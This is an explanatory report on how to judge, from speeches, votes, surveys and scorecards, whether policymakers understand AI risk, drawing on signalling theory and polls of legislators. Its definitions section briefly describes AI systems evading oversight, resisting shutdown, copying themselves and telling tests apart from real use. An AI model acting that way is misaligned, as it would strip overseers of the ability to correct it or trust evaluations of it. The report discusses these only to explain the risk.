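# Measuring Policymakers' Understanding of AI Risk from Observable Signals

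## What it means for a policymaker to understand AI risk

Governments are deciding what to do about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, and campaigners, companies and journalists regularly assert that the politicians in charge do or do not understand it. People can check these claims only against outward signs, such as survey answers, speeches, questions at hearings, signatures, votes and budgets. Some of these signs are better evidence than others. For example, a vote that alienates an ally is harder to fake than a remark. Judging them requires a clear definition of understanding that distinguishes it from worrying about AI or talking about it often.

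The policymakers in this report are legislators, who debate and vote on laws; their staff, who research, draft and advise; ministers, who run government departments; and officials, the civil servants who write and carry out the detailed rules.

### The risks

AI risk is possible harm from AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain, has contributions from over 100 experts. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, and sorts the risks into three groups. In misuse, someone sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier, as when criminals use it to find security holes in a company's software. In a malfunction, the system fails and can cause harm that nobody intended, for instance by inventing a fact that a user then relies on. Systemic risks are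 wider effects on society from the spread of AI through the economy. For example, publishers might stop hiring junior writers even though every system works as intended.

Loss of control is a type of malfunction in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. A chatbot that insults its user has malfunctioned, but this is not loss of control because its owner can switch it off.

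People often confuse three other common terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or at "all or almost all" of them in Bengio and colleagues' definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, not harms. Loss of control could be milder than extinction, and a vast catastrophe could happen without it, for example if a group used AI that followed their instructions to help build a biological weapon.

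The 2026 edition narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI ability and drops several subjects that the 2025 edition covered, including bias, privacy and copyright. A legislator might reasonably call these AI risks too, so one who speaks only about biased hiring software is still talking about AI risk.

### Five things that pass for one another

Suppose a member of parliament, Ruth Dekker, learns that a company will build a large data centre in her district. She makes six speeches about AI in one spring, all about electricity and jobs. These speeches show attention to AI, meaning that she has given the subject part of her limited time and speech. At a conference, she hears that some scientists fear AI could escape human control. She now has awareness of that risk, because she could tell a reporter that the fear exists, but she could not explain how AI might escape control.

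Then fraudsters clone a constituent's voice and use it to cheat his mother out of her savings. Dekker meets the family and concludes that AI is one of the gravest problems the country faces. Her concern is sincere, but it is about fraud, and a pollster who asked "How worried are you about AI?" would group her answer with those of people who fear extinction.

A policymaker can take a position on AI risk without understanding it. Suppose a legislator votes for a bill to license large AI developers because her party leader asks her to and she owes him a favour. After the vote, she has several long conversations with two researchers, and she can then explain how a licence might prevent harm, which harms it would not address, and where the researchers disagree. She now understands the issue, which may make her regret her vote or even worry less about AI.

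Being skilled at using AI is different from understanding its risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study of the public, notes that "AI literacy" tests that measure competence at using AI rarely cover its social side. A policymaker who drafts every speech with a chatbot may be no better at judging a licensing bill.

### A working definition in four parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding "a protean concept in philosophy", so measuring it in policymakers requires a working definition. One usable definition is the ability to tell the risks apart, explain how each would come about, say what experts disagree about, and see what a given policy would and would not change. An interviewer could test each of these four abilities with a question.

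A policymaker who understands AI risk can tell different kinds of risk apart. A gang using a chatbot to write ransomware is misuse, a coding assistant deleting a customer's files by mistake is a malfunction, and a publisher ceasing to hire junior copywriters is one of AI's wider effects on society. None of these is a loss of control. A legislator who files all three under "AI out of control" cannot tell the risks apart, even if she is very worried about them.

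Bengio and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system, and consciousness is not among them. The system must have the necessary abilities, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to shut it down. It must have a propensity to use these abilities, either because somebody directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to use them, for example with access to cloud computers or permission to move money.

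A well-briefed politician can recite those conditions without understanding them. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that a person can possess a correct explanation without grasping it, and that grasp is roughly an ability to recognise instances. He is writing about science, but the point applies to policymakers too. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a software agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A legislator who has grasped misalignment should see why this is an example of it without being told.

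A policymaker who understands AI risk can explain why some researchers fear loss of control and others dismiss it. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The answer "experts disagree" leaves out these reasons, and "scientists agree that AI could kill us" is false. The policymaker should also be able to explain why economists disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment. They are divided partly over whether AI will come to do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and partly over whether new kinds of work will appear.

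*If a bill made developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, what would it change and what would it not?* The tests might reveal that a model could help a novice make a weapon. They might also miss this, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. The bill would do nothing for the copywriters, and it could not recall models that the public has already downloaded.

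The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers, recommends that policymakers themselves ask similar questions of people who bring them proposals. The questions are what kind of risk the proposer has in mind, who or what the relevant actor is, what evidence the case rests on, what evidence would change the proposer's mind, and whether that evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. A legislator who cannot answer these questions about her own bill probably fails the fourth part of the definition.

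Any answer key needs a date, because the correct answers can change. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, based on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. A tester who still used that judgment as the correct answer a year or two later might mark down a legislator who had kept up with the news.

### Why the sceptic must be able to pass

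None of the four questions is about whether the legislator is worried, because a test that gives points for worry measures which side someone is on.

Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how people reason about disputed science, found this fault in a long-standing American survey question in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015). The question, used to measure scientific knowledge, asked whether it is true or false that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Kahan compared the answers of 2,000 Americans with their scores on an 18-item test of science comprehension. Among people of average comprehension, the less religious had about an 80% chance of answering correctly and the more religious about 30%. Higher comprehension did not help the more religious, and even those in the top 1% had only about a 23% chance. Yet the gap disappeared when the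 statement began with "According to the theory of evolution", so the religious respondents knew the theory but had declined to endorse it.

The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) provides separate evidence for the new wording. People who answered the reworded evolution question correctly scored 1.7 points higher on a nine-point scale of scientific knowledge than people who got it wrong. For the original question, the difference was 1.1 points. The Board also warned that a phrase mentioning scientists may reveal the correct answer to a respondent who knows nothing about the subject.

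Agreement without understanding is just as common. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, found that most citizens blame human activity for many kinds of environmental damage, including kinds that global warming could not cause, whether or not they "believe in" climate change. The believers among them agree with the scientists' conclusion but misunderstand the mechanism.

For AI, this means that asking "How, according to the researchers who fear it, could AI escape human control?" tests understanding better than asking "Do you think AI could escape human control?" The question should be open-ended rather than yes-or-no because of the tipping-off problem. Kahan studied ordinary citizens, and politicians may differ. But politicians who break with their party on a contested issue can lose a nomination as well as friends, so they probably feel at least as much pressure to give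 the expected answer.

Informed people reach different conclusions about AI risk. The Federation of American Scientists describes three outlooks, which are that AI is largely hype, that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades, and that it may lead to superintelligence. Shown the same evidence that AI speeds up cyberattacks, someone with the first outlook would call the danger overrated, someone with the second would expect defences to spread and catch up, and someone with the third might want a drastic new form of regulation. A person with any of these outlooks could pass or fail the four-part test.

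The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter way to separate understanding from agreement in *The Ideological Turing Test*, a Bet On It post that first appeared on Econlib in June 2011. Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives cannot explain what liberals think, and Caplan responded by proposing a contest. He adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation with a judge. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

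Stating an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts is a slightly different exercise, though people often describe this test that way. That exercise is closer to a debate format that a reader's comment on Econlib attributes to the Long Now Foundation, in which each debater had to restate the other's position to the other's satisfaction. Both versions suit AI risk. A legislator who finds loss of control far-fetched could answer written questions alongside five colleagues who fear it, with worried researchers as judges, and a worried legislator could do the reverse. Caplan sensibly cautions that the test should compare like with like, so the other respondents should be legislators, not computer scientists.

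The law professor Ilya Somin tried the impostor version and mostly failed to convince readers. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he said this was because readers already knew he was a libertarian and because he had not used much aggressive rhetoric. So the test partly measures mimicry, and a politician with a public record would need to be anonymous for it to work. The restating version avoids both problems, but it relies on the judgment of an opponent who may not want to accept any restatement. Neither version tests the fourth part of the definition, since a person can voice an argument perfectly and still misjudge what a bill would do.

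### A person, an office, an institution

A legislator who covers ten subjects does not need to know all of this herself. An aide may know it, and she can then get a good answer the same day, for as long as the aide stays. The knowledge may also be held by an institution, such as a parliament's research service or a ministry with engineers who can test a model themselves.

It is often unclear which of these a sign of understanding comes from. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and information technology minister, signed a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that mentions "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments, in which a developer promises to take specified precautions if its AI reaches specified levels of ability. The foreword is decent evidence that somebody in or near the ministry knows the field, but it doesn't show whether the minister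 could explain the terms unaided. Committee reports have the same limitation. *Regulating AI* (2026) checked which risks US state AI committees named in their reports and found that none mentioned multi-agent risk, the danger that arises when many AI systems interact. Some members may still know about this risk, and others may never have read their own committee's report.

For many purposes, the institution's understanding matters most. The Federation of American Scientists treats government capacity, meaning the ability to evaluate AI systems, interpret technical claims and deal credibly with developers, as the foundation for all its other recommendations. Without this capacity, it writes, policy becomes "reactive and dependent on external actors". According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), officials already tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested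 in it. What officials learn from them can be accurate, but an office that depends on it has no way to notice when it is wrong.

This dependence helps explain who wants to measure policymakers' understanding. A company's lobbyists benefit from knowing which offices would recognize a weak technical claim and which would accept it. Advocates for stricter or fewer rules need to decide whom to brief and to find out whether the last briefing was understood. Researchers want to know whether a government that does nothing is uninformed or unpersuaded, because more information might help only if it is uninformed. Voters have the most obvious interest because they choose the people who will decide, but they have the least time to investigate.

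Some of these measurers also have a stake in the result. Kahan complains that advocacy groups in the climate debate kept publishing polls that showed overwhelming support for action, some with questions likely to steer respondents towards the desired answer. He suspects the groups hoped that reporting majority support would help create it. A campaign that counts how many legislators "get" AI risk faces the same temptation, and a company that opposes new rules has reason to count anyone who proposes them as ignorant.

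## When a word or an act is evidence of understanding

Suppose a reporter hears a legislator mention existential risk in a speech and wonders whether he understands it. The speech is a signal, meaning any observable word or act that can be evidence of what a policymaker knows. Many legislators who understand AI risk would give such a speech, but so would some who do not. How much the reporter should change her mind depends on how much more common such speeches are among legislators who understand the risk than among those who do not. People easily forget this comparison when a speech sounds good.

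### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone who understands would send the signal, divided by the probability that someone who does not understand would send it. A ratio above 1 is evidence of understanding, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

The likelihood ratio is simplest to use with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the new odds. This is a form of Bayes' rule. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the economic theory of signals, uses the rule to describe how a rational observer interprets a signal, considering how common each type of sender is and how often each type sends that signal.

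Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of legislators understand AI risk. Of those who do, 60% give a speech that mentions existential risk, as do 20% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the speech raises the odds that a legislator understands AI risk from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. Equivalently, in a legislature of 1,000 people, 60 of the 100 who understand would give the speech, as would 180 of the other 900, so 60 of the 240 speakers would understand AI risk.

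At a hearing the next week, a witness claims that nobody could lose control of an AI system unless it were conscious. The same legislator, without notes, asks why consciousness would matter if the system could already copy itself and resist a shutdown. Suppose 30% of legislators who understand would ever make such a correction, compared with 2% of those who do not. The correction is then 15 times as likely from a legislator who understands, so the odds that he does rise to 45 to 9, or about 83%. Most legislators who understand would never make this correction, but it is strong evidence because those who do not understand are much less likely to make it.

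Silence is much weaker evidence. In this example, 40% of those who understand give no such speech, compared with 80% of those who do not. Silence is therefore half as likely from a legislator who understands, and the 10% chance that a legislator understands falls only to about 5%. A campaign that labelled every silent legislator ignorant would be right about 95% of the time, but it could be right 90% of the time by labelling every legislator ignorant without listening to any speeches.

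The starting figure also matters. If the speaker sat on a technology committee where half the members understood AI risk, the same speech would raise the chance from 50% to 75%.

### Two speeches from one text

Suppose the legislator gives his speech again at a university, reading from the same text, which an aide wrote. If the reporter multiplied the odds by 3 again, she would raise the chance from 25% to 50%. By that method, five readings of one text would raise the chance from 10% to 96%.

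The mistake is to treat the second speech as independent of the first. Once the text is in the folder, a legislator who does not understand it is almost as likely to reuse it as one who does. If those chances are 88% and 90% respectively, the likelihood ratio for the second speech is about 1.02, which raises the probability that the legislator understands from 25% to 25.4%. The reporter should be just as cautious about a newsletter, an opinion article and a social media post that all come from one briefing, or about ten members of a party who all read from it, because these are mostly evidence about whoever wrote the briefing.

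The correction at the hearing is better evidence partly because it doesn't seem to have come from the aide. But if the witness had submitted his testimony in advance, the aide might have spotted the error and suggested the question. If that possibility raises from 2% to 10% the share of legislators who would make the correction without understanding, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 3, and the probability that the legislator understands falls from 83% to 50%.

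### Cheap talk and position-taking

Many speeches are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and that the informed and the uninformed can make them equally easily. Cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who talks to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the sender will be vague, revealing only a range that contains the truth, and that talk is more informative when their preferences are more similar.

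An invented example shows where the vagueness comes from. Ruth Dekker, the member of parliament with the data centre in her district, privately rates her understanding of AI risk on a scale from 0 to 10. A constituent thinks every score is equally likely, and Dekker would like him to guess one point too high. If he believed exact scores, she would add a point, he would learn to subtract it, and she would add another. But she can still make a rough claim honestly. Suppose she calls herself "a beginner" if her score is below 3 and "well informed" if it is above 3, and he guesses the middle of the range she indicates, either 1.5 or 6.5. If her score is exactly 3, she wants him to guess 4, which is equally far from both guesses, so she has no reason to prefer either label. Below 3 she prefers the lower guess, and above 3 the higher one. If she wanted him to guess 2.5 or more points too high,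 he could learn nothing even from the rough claim.

Most politicians probably want to seem as well informed as possible, however much they know. Such a politician will always pick the most impressive claim available, so a sensible listener will ignore it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), talk can reveal everything when the speaker and the listener have identical interests, but is uninformative when their interests are directly opposed. This suggests that what a legislator tells her own aide, who has to decide what to brief her on, is better evidence than what she tells a reporter.

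A false claim can have consequences for the speaker, though. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to information that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify. A legislator's claim to have read a technical report falls somewhere in between if the listener has read it too and might ask about a specific chapter.

Legislators have a good reason to talk that has little to do with showing what they know. In *Congress*, the political scientist David Mayhew (1974) calls it position-taking, which means publicly stating a judgement that voters, interest groups or other political actors are likely to care about. The position-taker is "a speaker rather than a doer" whose supporters reward the statement itself. Mayhew later wrote that "politicians often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects" (quoted in Highton and Rocca, 2005, *Beyond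 the Roll-Call Arena*).

One congressman in Mayhew's book told audiences at home about an act he had sponsored. He noticed that they took in only that the act might help people, so he stopped mentioning his own role and stressed his support for it. After that, listeners could not have told him apart from a colleague who had merely approved of the act. Economists call it pooling when people of different types all send the same signal, and in Sobel's model a receiver learns nothing from such a signal.

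### A high price shows conviction, not comprehension

A reporter who distrusts talk might look for acts that require a legislator to give up money, time, votes or allies. These costly signals are harder to fake, but they are mainly evidence of how much somebody cares. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) give the example of somebody who pays $100 to propose a new policy. An observer can conclude that replacing the old policy is worth at least $100 to the proposer, but not that the proposer has correctly predicted what the new policy would do.

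A signal can distinguish two kinds of people only if one kind needs less money or effort to send it. This is the central idea of *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which studies employers who can see an applicant's education but not their ability. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would net 0.5 if they got the education, so they skip it and keep 1. More productive workers would net 1.25, so they get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them nothing. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

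If education were equally burdensome for everybody, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence also points out that a signal may be less burdensome for people with one ability but not for people with another. This is the difficulty with using personal sacrifices to measure understanding of AI risk. A legislator who defies her party leaders over AI loses allies whether or not she can explain how AI might escape human control. She loses less if she has a safe seat or was planning to retire, and neither makes her better informed.

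Suppose 30% of the legislators who are convinced that AI is dangerous would defy their leaders over it, compared with 3% of the others. Defiance then has a likelihood ratio of 10 as evidence of conviction. But if conviction is equally common among those who understand AI risk and those who do not, the ratio as evidence of understanding is 1. Conviction may lead some people to study the subject. If half of those who understand AI risk are convinced, compared with a quarter of those who do not, the ratio rises to about 1.7, still lower than the ratio of 3 for the free speech in the earlier example. A sceptic who understands the arguments would also have no reason to defy their leaders.

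A loss someone suffers for taking a position is sometimes not even good evidence of conviction, because the person did not expect it. According to Mayhew, House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's losing presidential candidate in 1964, had their vote shares fall significantly further that year than colleagues who had not signed. The signers apparently thought the association would win them votes.

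The best signals of understanding are easy for someone who understands and hard for everyone else. A legislator who understands AI might correct a witness in ten seconds, notice on a first read of a draft bill that its testing rule would not cover models people have already downloaded, or restate an opponent's argument well enough to satisfy the opponent. Attending a weekend course on machine learning takes everyone the same two days, so it mostly shows interest. An exam at the end would be better evidence of understanding, because it would be easier for those who had followed the lectures.

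The employers in Spence's model eventually find out how productive each worker is, so they can revise their beliefs about what education indicates. Someone who rates legislators rarely finds out which of them understood, so a wrong belief about a signal can last for years. One remedy would be to interview a sample of legislators, give them the four-part test of understanding, and check which speeches and acts were more common among those who did well.

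### Other reasons to sound informed

To estimate a signal's likelihood ratio, one has to imagine the ways a legislator who does not understand AI risk could still have sent it, and there are usually several.

The most obvious reason a statement may not reflect a policymaker's own understanding is that someone on the staff wrote it. Mayhew lists ghostwritten books, alongside speeches and newsletters, among the ways members of Congress take positions. He also describes how an office normally prepares two form letters on a controversial issue, one for constituents in favour and one for those against, worded so that they do not directly contradict each other. A constituent who receives a thoughtful letter about AI might reasonably believe that their representative has thought about it, but the reasoning may have come from an aide or a chatbot. Legislators who understand AI risk use speechwriters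 too, so a ghostwritten speech is not evidence of ignorance. It is weaker evidence of understanding, though, because good drafting makes informed and uninformed legislators sound alike.

Party leaders may also supply the words. If twenty members of one party start talking about "frontier models" in the same week, they have probably received the same talking points. A lobbyist may provide an amendment with precise technical definitions, and the same sentences may appear in bills from several offices. Lobby groups can also offer money and volunteers. Mayhew describes postal unions that closely watched the congressional committees responsible for the post office and gave both to members who did what the unions wanted on pay. A legislator's detailed position on AI could have a similar origin.

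Constituents' letters can make a legislator knowledgeable about one case and nothing else. After meeting the family that lost its savings to a cloned voice, Dekker could probably describe that fraud in more detail than most computer scientists, and she would sound convincing in a debate about it. Asking her about a different risk would show whether her knowledge extends beyond that case.

On subjects that the public knows little about, legislators may take their lead from the government. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), the political scientists Miller and Stokes found that members of Congress looked to the executive branch for guidance on foreign affairs. The same may be true of AI risk, so a legislator's sound position could reflect what a few ministry officials know. A legislator may also repeat a scientist's warning simply because she trusts him. She might be right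 to trust him, but she might not be able to tell an interviewer what would change his mind.

Even a legislator who raises an issue early may have reasons other than understanding it. Mayhew suggests that politicians in electoral danger have a reason to gamble on new issues, and one of his examples is Senator Joseph McCarthy. After a close primary in 1946, McCarthy feared defeat in 1952 and was looking for a cause. At a dinner in 1950, his companions offered suggestions, and he settled on Communism. Similarly, a legislator who talked about superintelligence before any of his colleagues may have read more than they had, or he may have been more worried about losing his seat.

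### Relying on other people's knowledge

One objection to this is that legislators do not need to understand most of what they vote on. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins start from the familiar complaint that legislators cannot recall the details of legislation, and ask whether this makes their decisions bad. In *Who Controls?*, they argue that a legislator can often decide well by relying on cues, such as advice from a colleague or lobby group whose interests she knows.

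In their model, a legislature asks an expert body, such as a committee or a ministry, to propose a change and then accepts or rejects it. The legislature can end up worse off than before only if the experts want a different outcome than it does and it knows too little to judge whether their proposal is better than current law.

Even then, a legislator can learn from an informed third party if any one of four conditions holds. The third party may have taken a visible action that required a sacrifice, which shows how much he cares about the outcome. He may face a penalty for lying, such as losing his reputation or his access to her office. He may want the same things she does. Or someone else may be likely to check his claims. Suppose an adviser would gain $8 if the legislator accepted proposal X and $13 if she accepted proposal Y, both of which would harm her, and the penalty for lying is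 $10. He would lie for Y but not for X. If he assures her that the proposal is good for her, she can at least conclude that it isn't X.

Institutions can supply these conditions. Lupia and McCubbins argued that ordinary members of the US Congress were well placed to learn because the president, the two chambers and rival committees all had reasons to expose one another's false claims. British backbenchers had far fewer competing sources of information, and members of the Japanese parliament were slightly better off.

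If this is right, a legislator could fail the interview and still vote the same way she would have after years of study. Anyone who only wants to predict her vote might learn more by asking whom she trusts.

But cues are less reliable on a new issue. Slides from a talk by Lupia (2004) say that, when there are no penalties or checks, a speaker can persuade a listener only if she believes that he shares her interests and knows the subject. If she lacks enough prior information, she will do well only if those beliefs are correct. A legislator who has spent twenty years on farm subsidies has seen which groups' predictions came true. She has no comparable record for loss of control, and she cannot wait to see whether a forecast about future AI systems is accurate before she votes.

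All four conditions are weaker here. A penalty for lying deters little if nobody can prove the lie. Making a sacrifice still shows only that the informant cares. The legislator may struggle to tell whether she and the informant share the same goals, since a developer and a campaigner can both sincerely say they want safe AI and disagree about how much delay to accept for it. The people best able to check a claim about a company's newest model may work for that company.

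A legislator who relies on cues about AI risk needs at least enough understanding to choose them well. An interviewer could ask her what her main adviser would lose by misleading her, and who would catch him. If she can answer, she may have a good substitute for expertise, but if she says that he "knows all about computers", she is probably relying on luck.

### Published scorecards

Suppose a campaign group starts publishing a score for every legislator and awards points for mentioning existential risk in a speech. A legislator can earn the points with a single sentence, and has reason to care about the score. Mayhew notes that ratings by groups such as Americans for Democratic Action helped people decide where to spend their electoral resources, and that some interest groups made a show of rewarding or punishing legislators for their positions.

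Before the scorecard, 60% of legislators who understood gave the speech, as did 20% of those who didn't understand. Suppose the figures afterwards are 90% and 80%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1, so the speech now raises a 10% chance that a legislator understands to only 11%. The group would see many more speeches and might announce that legislators were beginning to understand.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in the 1970s when writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics such as test scores, and added that using them for control also distorts the activity they are meant to monitor. Legislators, for example, could neglect their work to improve their scores. In Sobel's standard model,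 all but the lowest type of sender have to waste resources on signals to avoid being mistaken for someone less able. A legislator who understands AI risk might similarly spend a week on a showy speech to stand out from colleagues who read from a script, and have no time left to fix a bill.

The group could make its scorecard harder to game by giving points for things that are easier to do if you understand AI risk, such as answering unexpected questions well. But the questions would have to change every time, because staff would collect the old ones and rehearse the answers. The group could also keep its criteria secret. That would prevent legislators from performing for the score, but it would also prevent them from challenging it, and nobody outside the group could check whether it had chosen criteria that favoured its friends.

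## Surveys and knowledge tests of politicians

The simplest way to find out what politicians know about AI is to ask them. A member of parliament (MP) answering an anonymous poll has no voters or party leaders to impress, so her answers are probably more honest than her speeches. Her answers can still be wrong, because people do not always notice the gaps in their own knowledge.

### What politicians say they know

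Appraise, a British network for people who work on AI policy, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 108 MPs online in May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. The news site Verdict reported that 45% thought AI was developing too fast, and that 69% lacked confidence in existing regulators' ability to govern it. Since only 23% felt that they understood AI's implications, at least 46% must have doubted the regulators without claiming that understanding. Their doubts may be reasonable, since an MP doesn't need to understand AI to know that a regulator employs few engineers.

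The 23% is hard to interpret because the question didn't specify a risk. Ruth Dekker might say she understands AI's implications while thinking only of the voice-cloning fraud. A colleague who used to do AI research might say she doesn't, because she knows how much is uncertain. Two MPs with identical knowledge could also answer differently if one compared herself with her colleagues and the other with specialists. Some of the press coverage presented the MPs' self-assessments as fact. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reported that 23% of MPs "understand the full implications of the technology", adding the word "full".

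Appraise released more results later in 2023. Carter reported in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the proliferation of AI-generated content, while 57% were comfortable with AI filtering their email for spam or fraud. On AI making decisions about harmful content, 32% either had no leaning or did not know. Separating those two answers would help, because an MP who has weighed the arguments and has no leaning differs from one who has never heard them. The release has the same 44% of optimists and 27% of pessimists that DIGIT reported in June, so it probably came from the same poll and cannot show whether MPs had grown more confident. Appraise does not appear to have published a second wave.

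More recent polls of people in politics mostly measure their policy preferences. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of US congressional aides supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. If the questionnaire used the word "reasonable", it made that option hard to refuse. Whatever the wording, an aide could choose the option without knowing what either set of rules would contain.

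Evidence about what those aides know is mostly anecdotal. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recalls aides telling him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. He hears from aides who ask for help, and they may know less than other aides or may just be more willing to admit what they don't know.

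Zambia's National Assembly came closer to measuring knowledge when it sent a questionnaire to all its MPs and staff before designing a training course. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents indicated that they understood the ethical considerations around AI, and 47% the privacy concerns. The same exercise found widespread misconceptions, so some respondents may have understood less than they thought. The figures combine MPs with staff, and the course was mainly about using AI safely inside a parliament.

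No published poll of members of the US Congress or the European Parliament appears to ask whether they understand AI risk.

### State legislators and local officials in the United States

In December 2021, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators, inviting them to take a short online survey about state AI policy. The same legislators had been the subjects of an earlier email experiment. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2%. The researchers published the results in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, alongside case studies of state bills.

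The best-known results come from questions that asked legislators to choose whichever of two statements was closest to their view, even if neither was exactly right. In one pair, 65% chose the statement that waiting was too risky and regulation should start now over "It is too soon to regulate AI; we don't know enough about it yet". Neither statement fully matched the view of a legislator who thought that nobody knew enough about AI but that regulation should start anyway. In another pair, 73% chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one that called its benefits tremendous and its risks not too difficult to address. A legislator who expected both tremendous benefits and serious risks could not choose a statement that included both.

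These answers measure concern and policy preferences, and they predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The survey introduced AI with examples such as spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving cars, and no question mentioned loss of control. A legislator who called the risks a major concern was probably thinking of biased policing or lost privacy. Because 96% of respondents supported careful management of AI, that question cannot distinguish legislators who understand AI from those who do not.

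Some questions gave legislators a sentence or two of argument on each side before asking for their opinion. On using AI to predict where crime will occur, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. On self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%. Legislators probably judged police AI partly by what they already thought of the police, since it seems unlikely that Republicans understood self-driving cars as well as Democrats did but understood police AI much less well.

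The survey did ask about knowledge, including how much the respondent had heard about AI "before today", with four answers from "Nothing at all" to "A lot". It also asked how far the respondent had personally been involved in AI policy, and gave a list of activities to tick, including following the issue, meeting lobbyists, and voting on or sponsoring a bill. The article prints these questions but does not report the answers. The list is better than the question about how much respondents had heard, because a researcher could check a claimed vote or sponsorship against the public record. But staff were allowed to complete the survey, so an aide might have ticked activities the legislator had never done, or left out ones the legislator had done.

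For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. They asked whether the officials would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across both waves, 30% said yes and just over half said no (52% in the paper's summary and 54% in its main text). Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they may have been right not to study AI.

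Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, though with samples of this size, chance could account for about 6 points of that rise. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

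Hatz and colleagues found no significant change over that year in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance or the other specific areas covered, or in their support for any specific policy. The shift in officials' attitudes therefore looks more like a change of mood after ChatGPT than a better grasp of how AI might cause harm. The evidence is weak, though, because each official saw only some of the questions, including five of the fifteen on specific policies, so the survey could have missed a modest change. Different people also answered in each wave, so the results can't show whether any individual official changed their mind.

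About a quarter of the officials chose "I don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts, and about a fifth did when asked about its effect on inequality. Hatz and colleagues counted these answers as neutral in their main statistical analysis. They warned that ignorance and neutrality may differ, and they checked their results with another method. A study of understanding should record "I don't know" separately, because it may be the most useful answer.

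### The politicians who did not answer

A poll of 100 of the 650 MPs has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way for an answer given by half of them. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people polled, and it gives 9.8 points. That is too high here because sampling error shrinks as a poll covers more of the House, and would be zero if all 650 MPs answered. The finite-population correction therefore multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the whole group. For this poll, that is √(550/649), or about 0.92. The margin is smaller for shares far from 50%. For Appraise's 23%, from 108 MPs, it is about 7 points, giving a range of roughly 16% to 30%.

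This calculation assumes that the respondents were a random sample, but MPs choose whether to answer. An MP who finds AI dull has a reason to skip a survey about it, and she is probably less likely than average to feel that she understands it.

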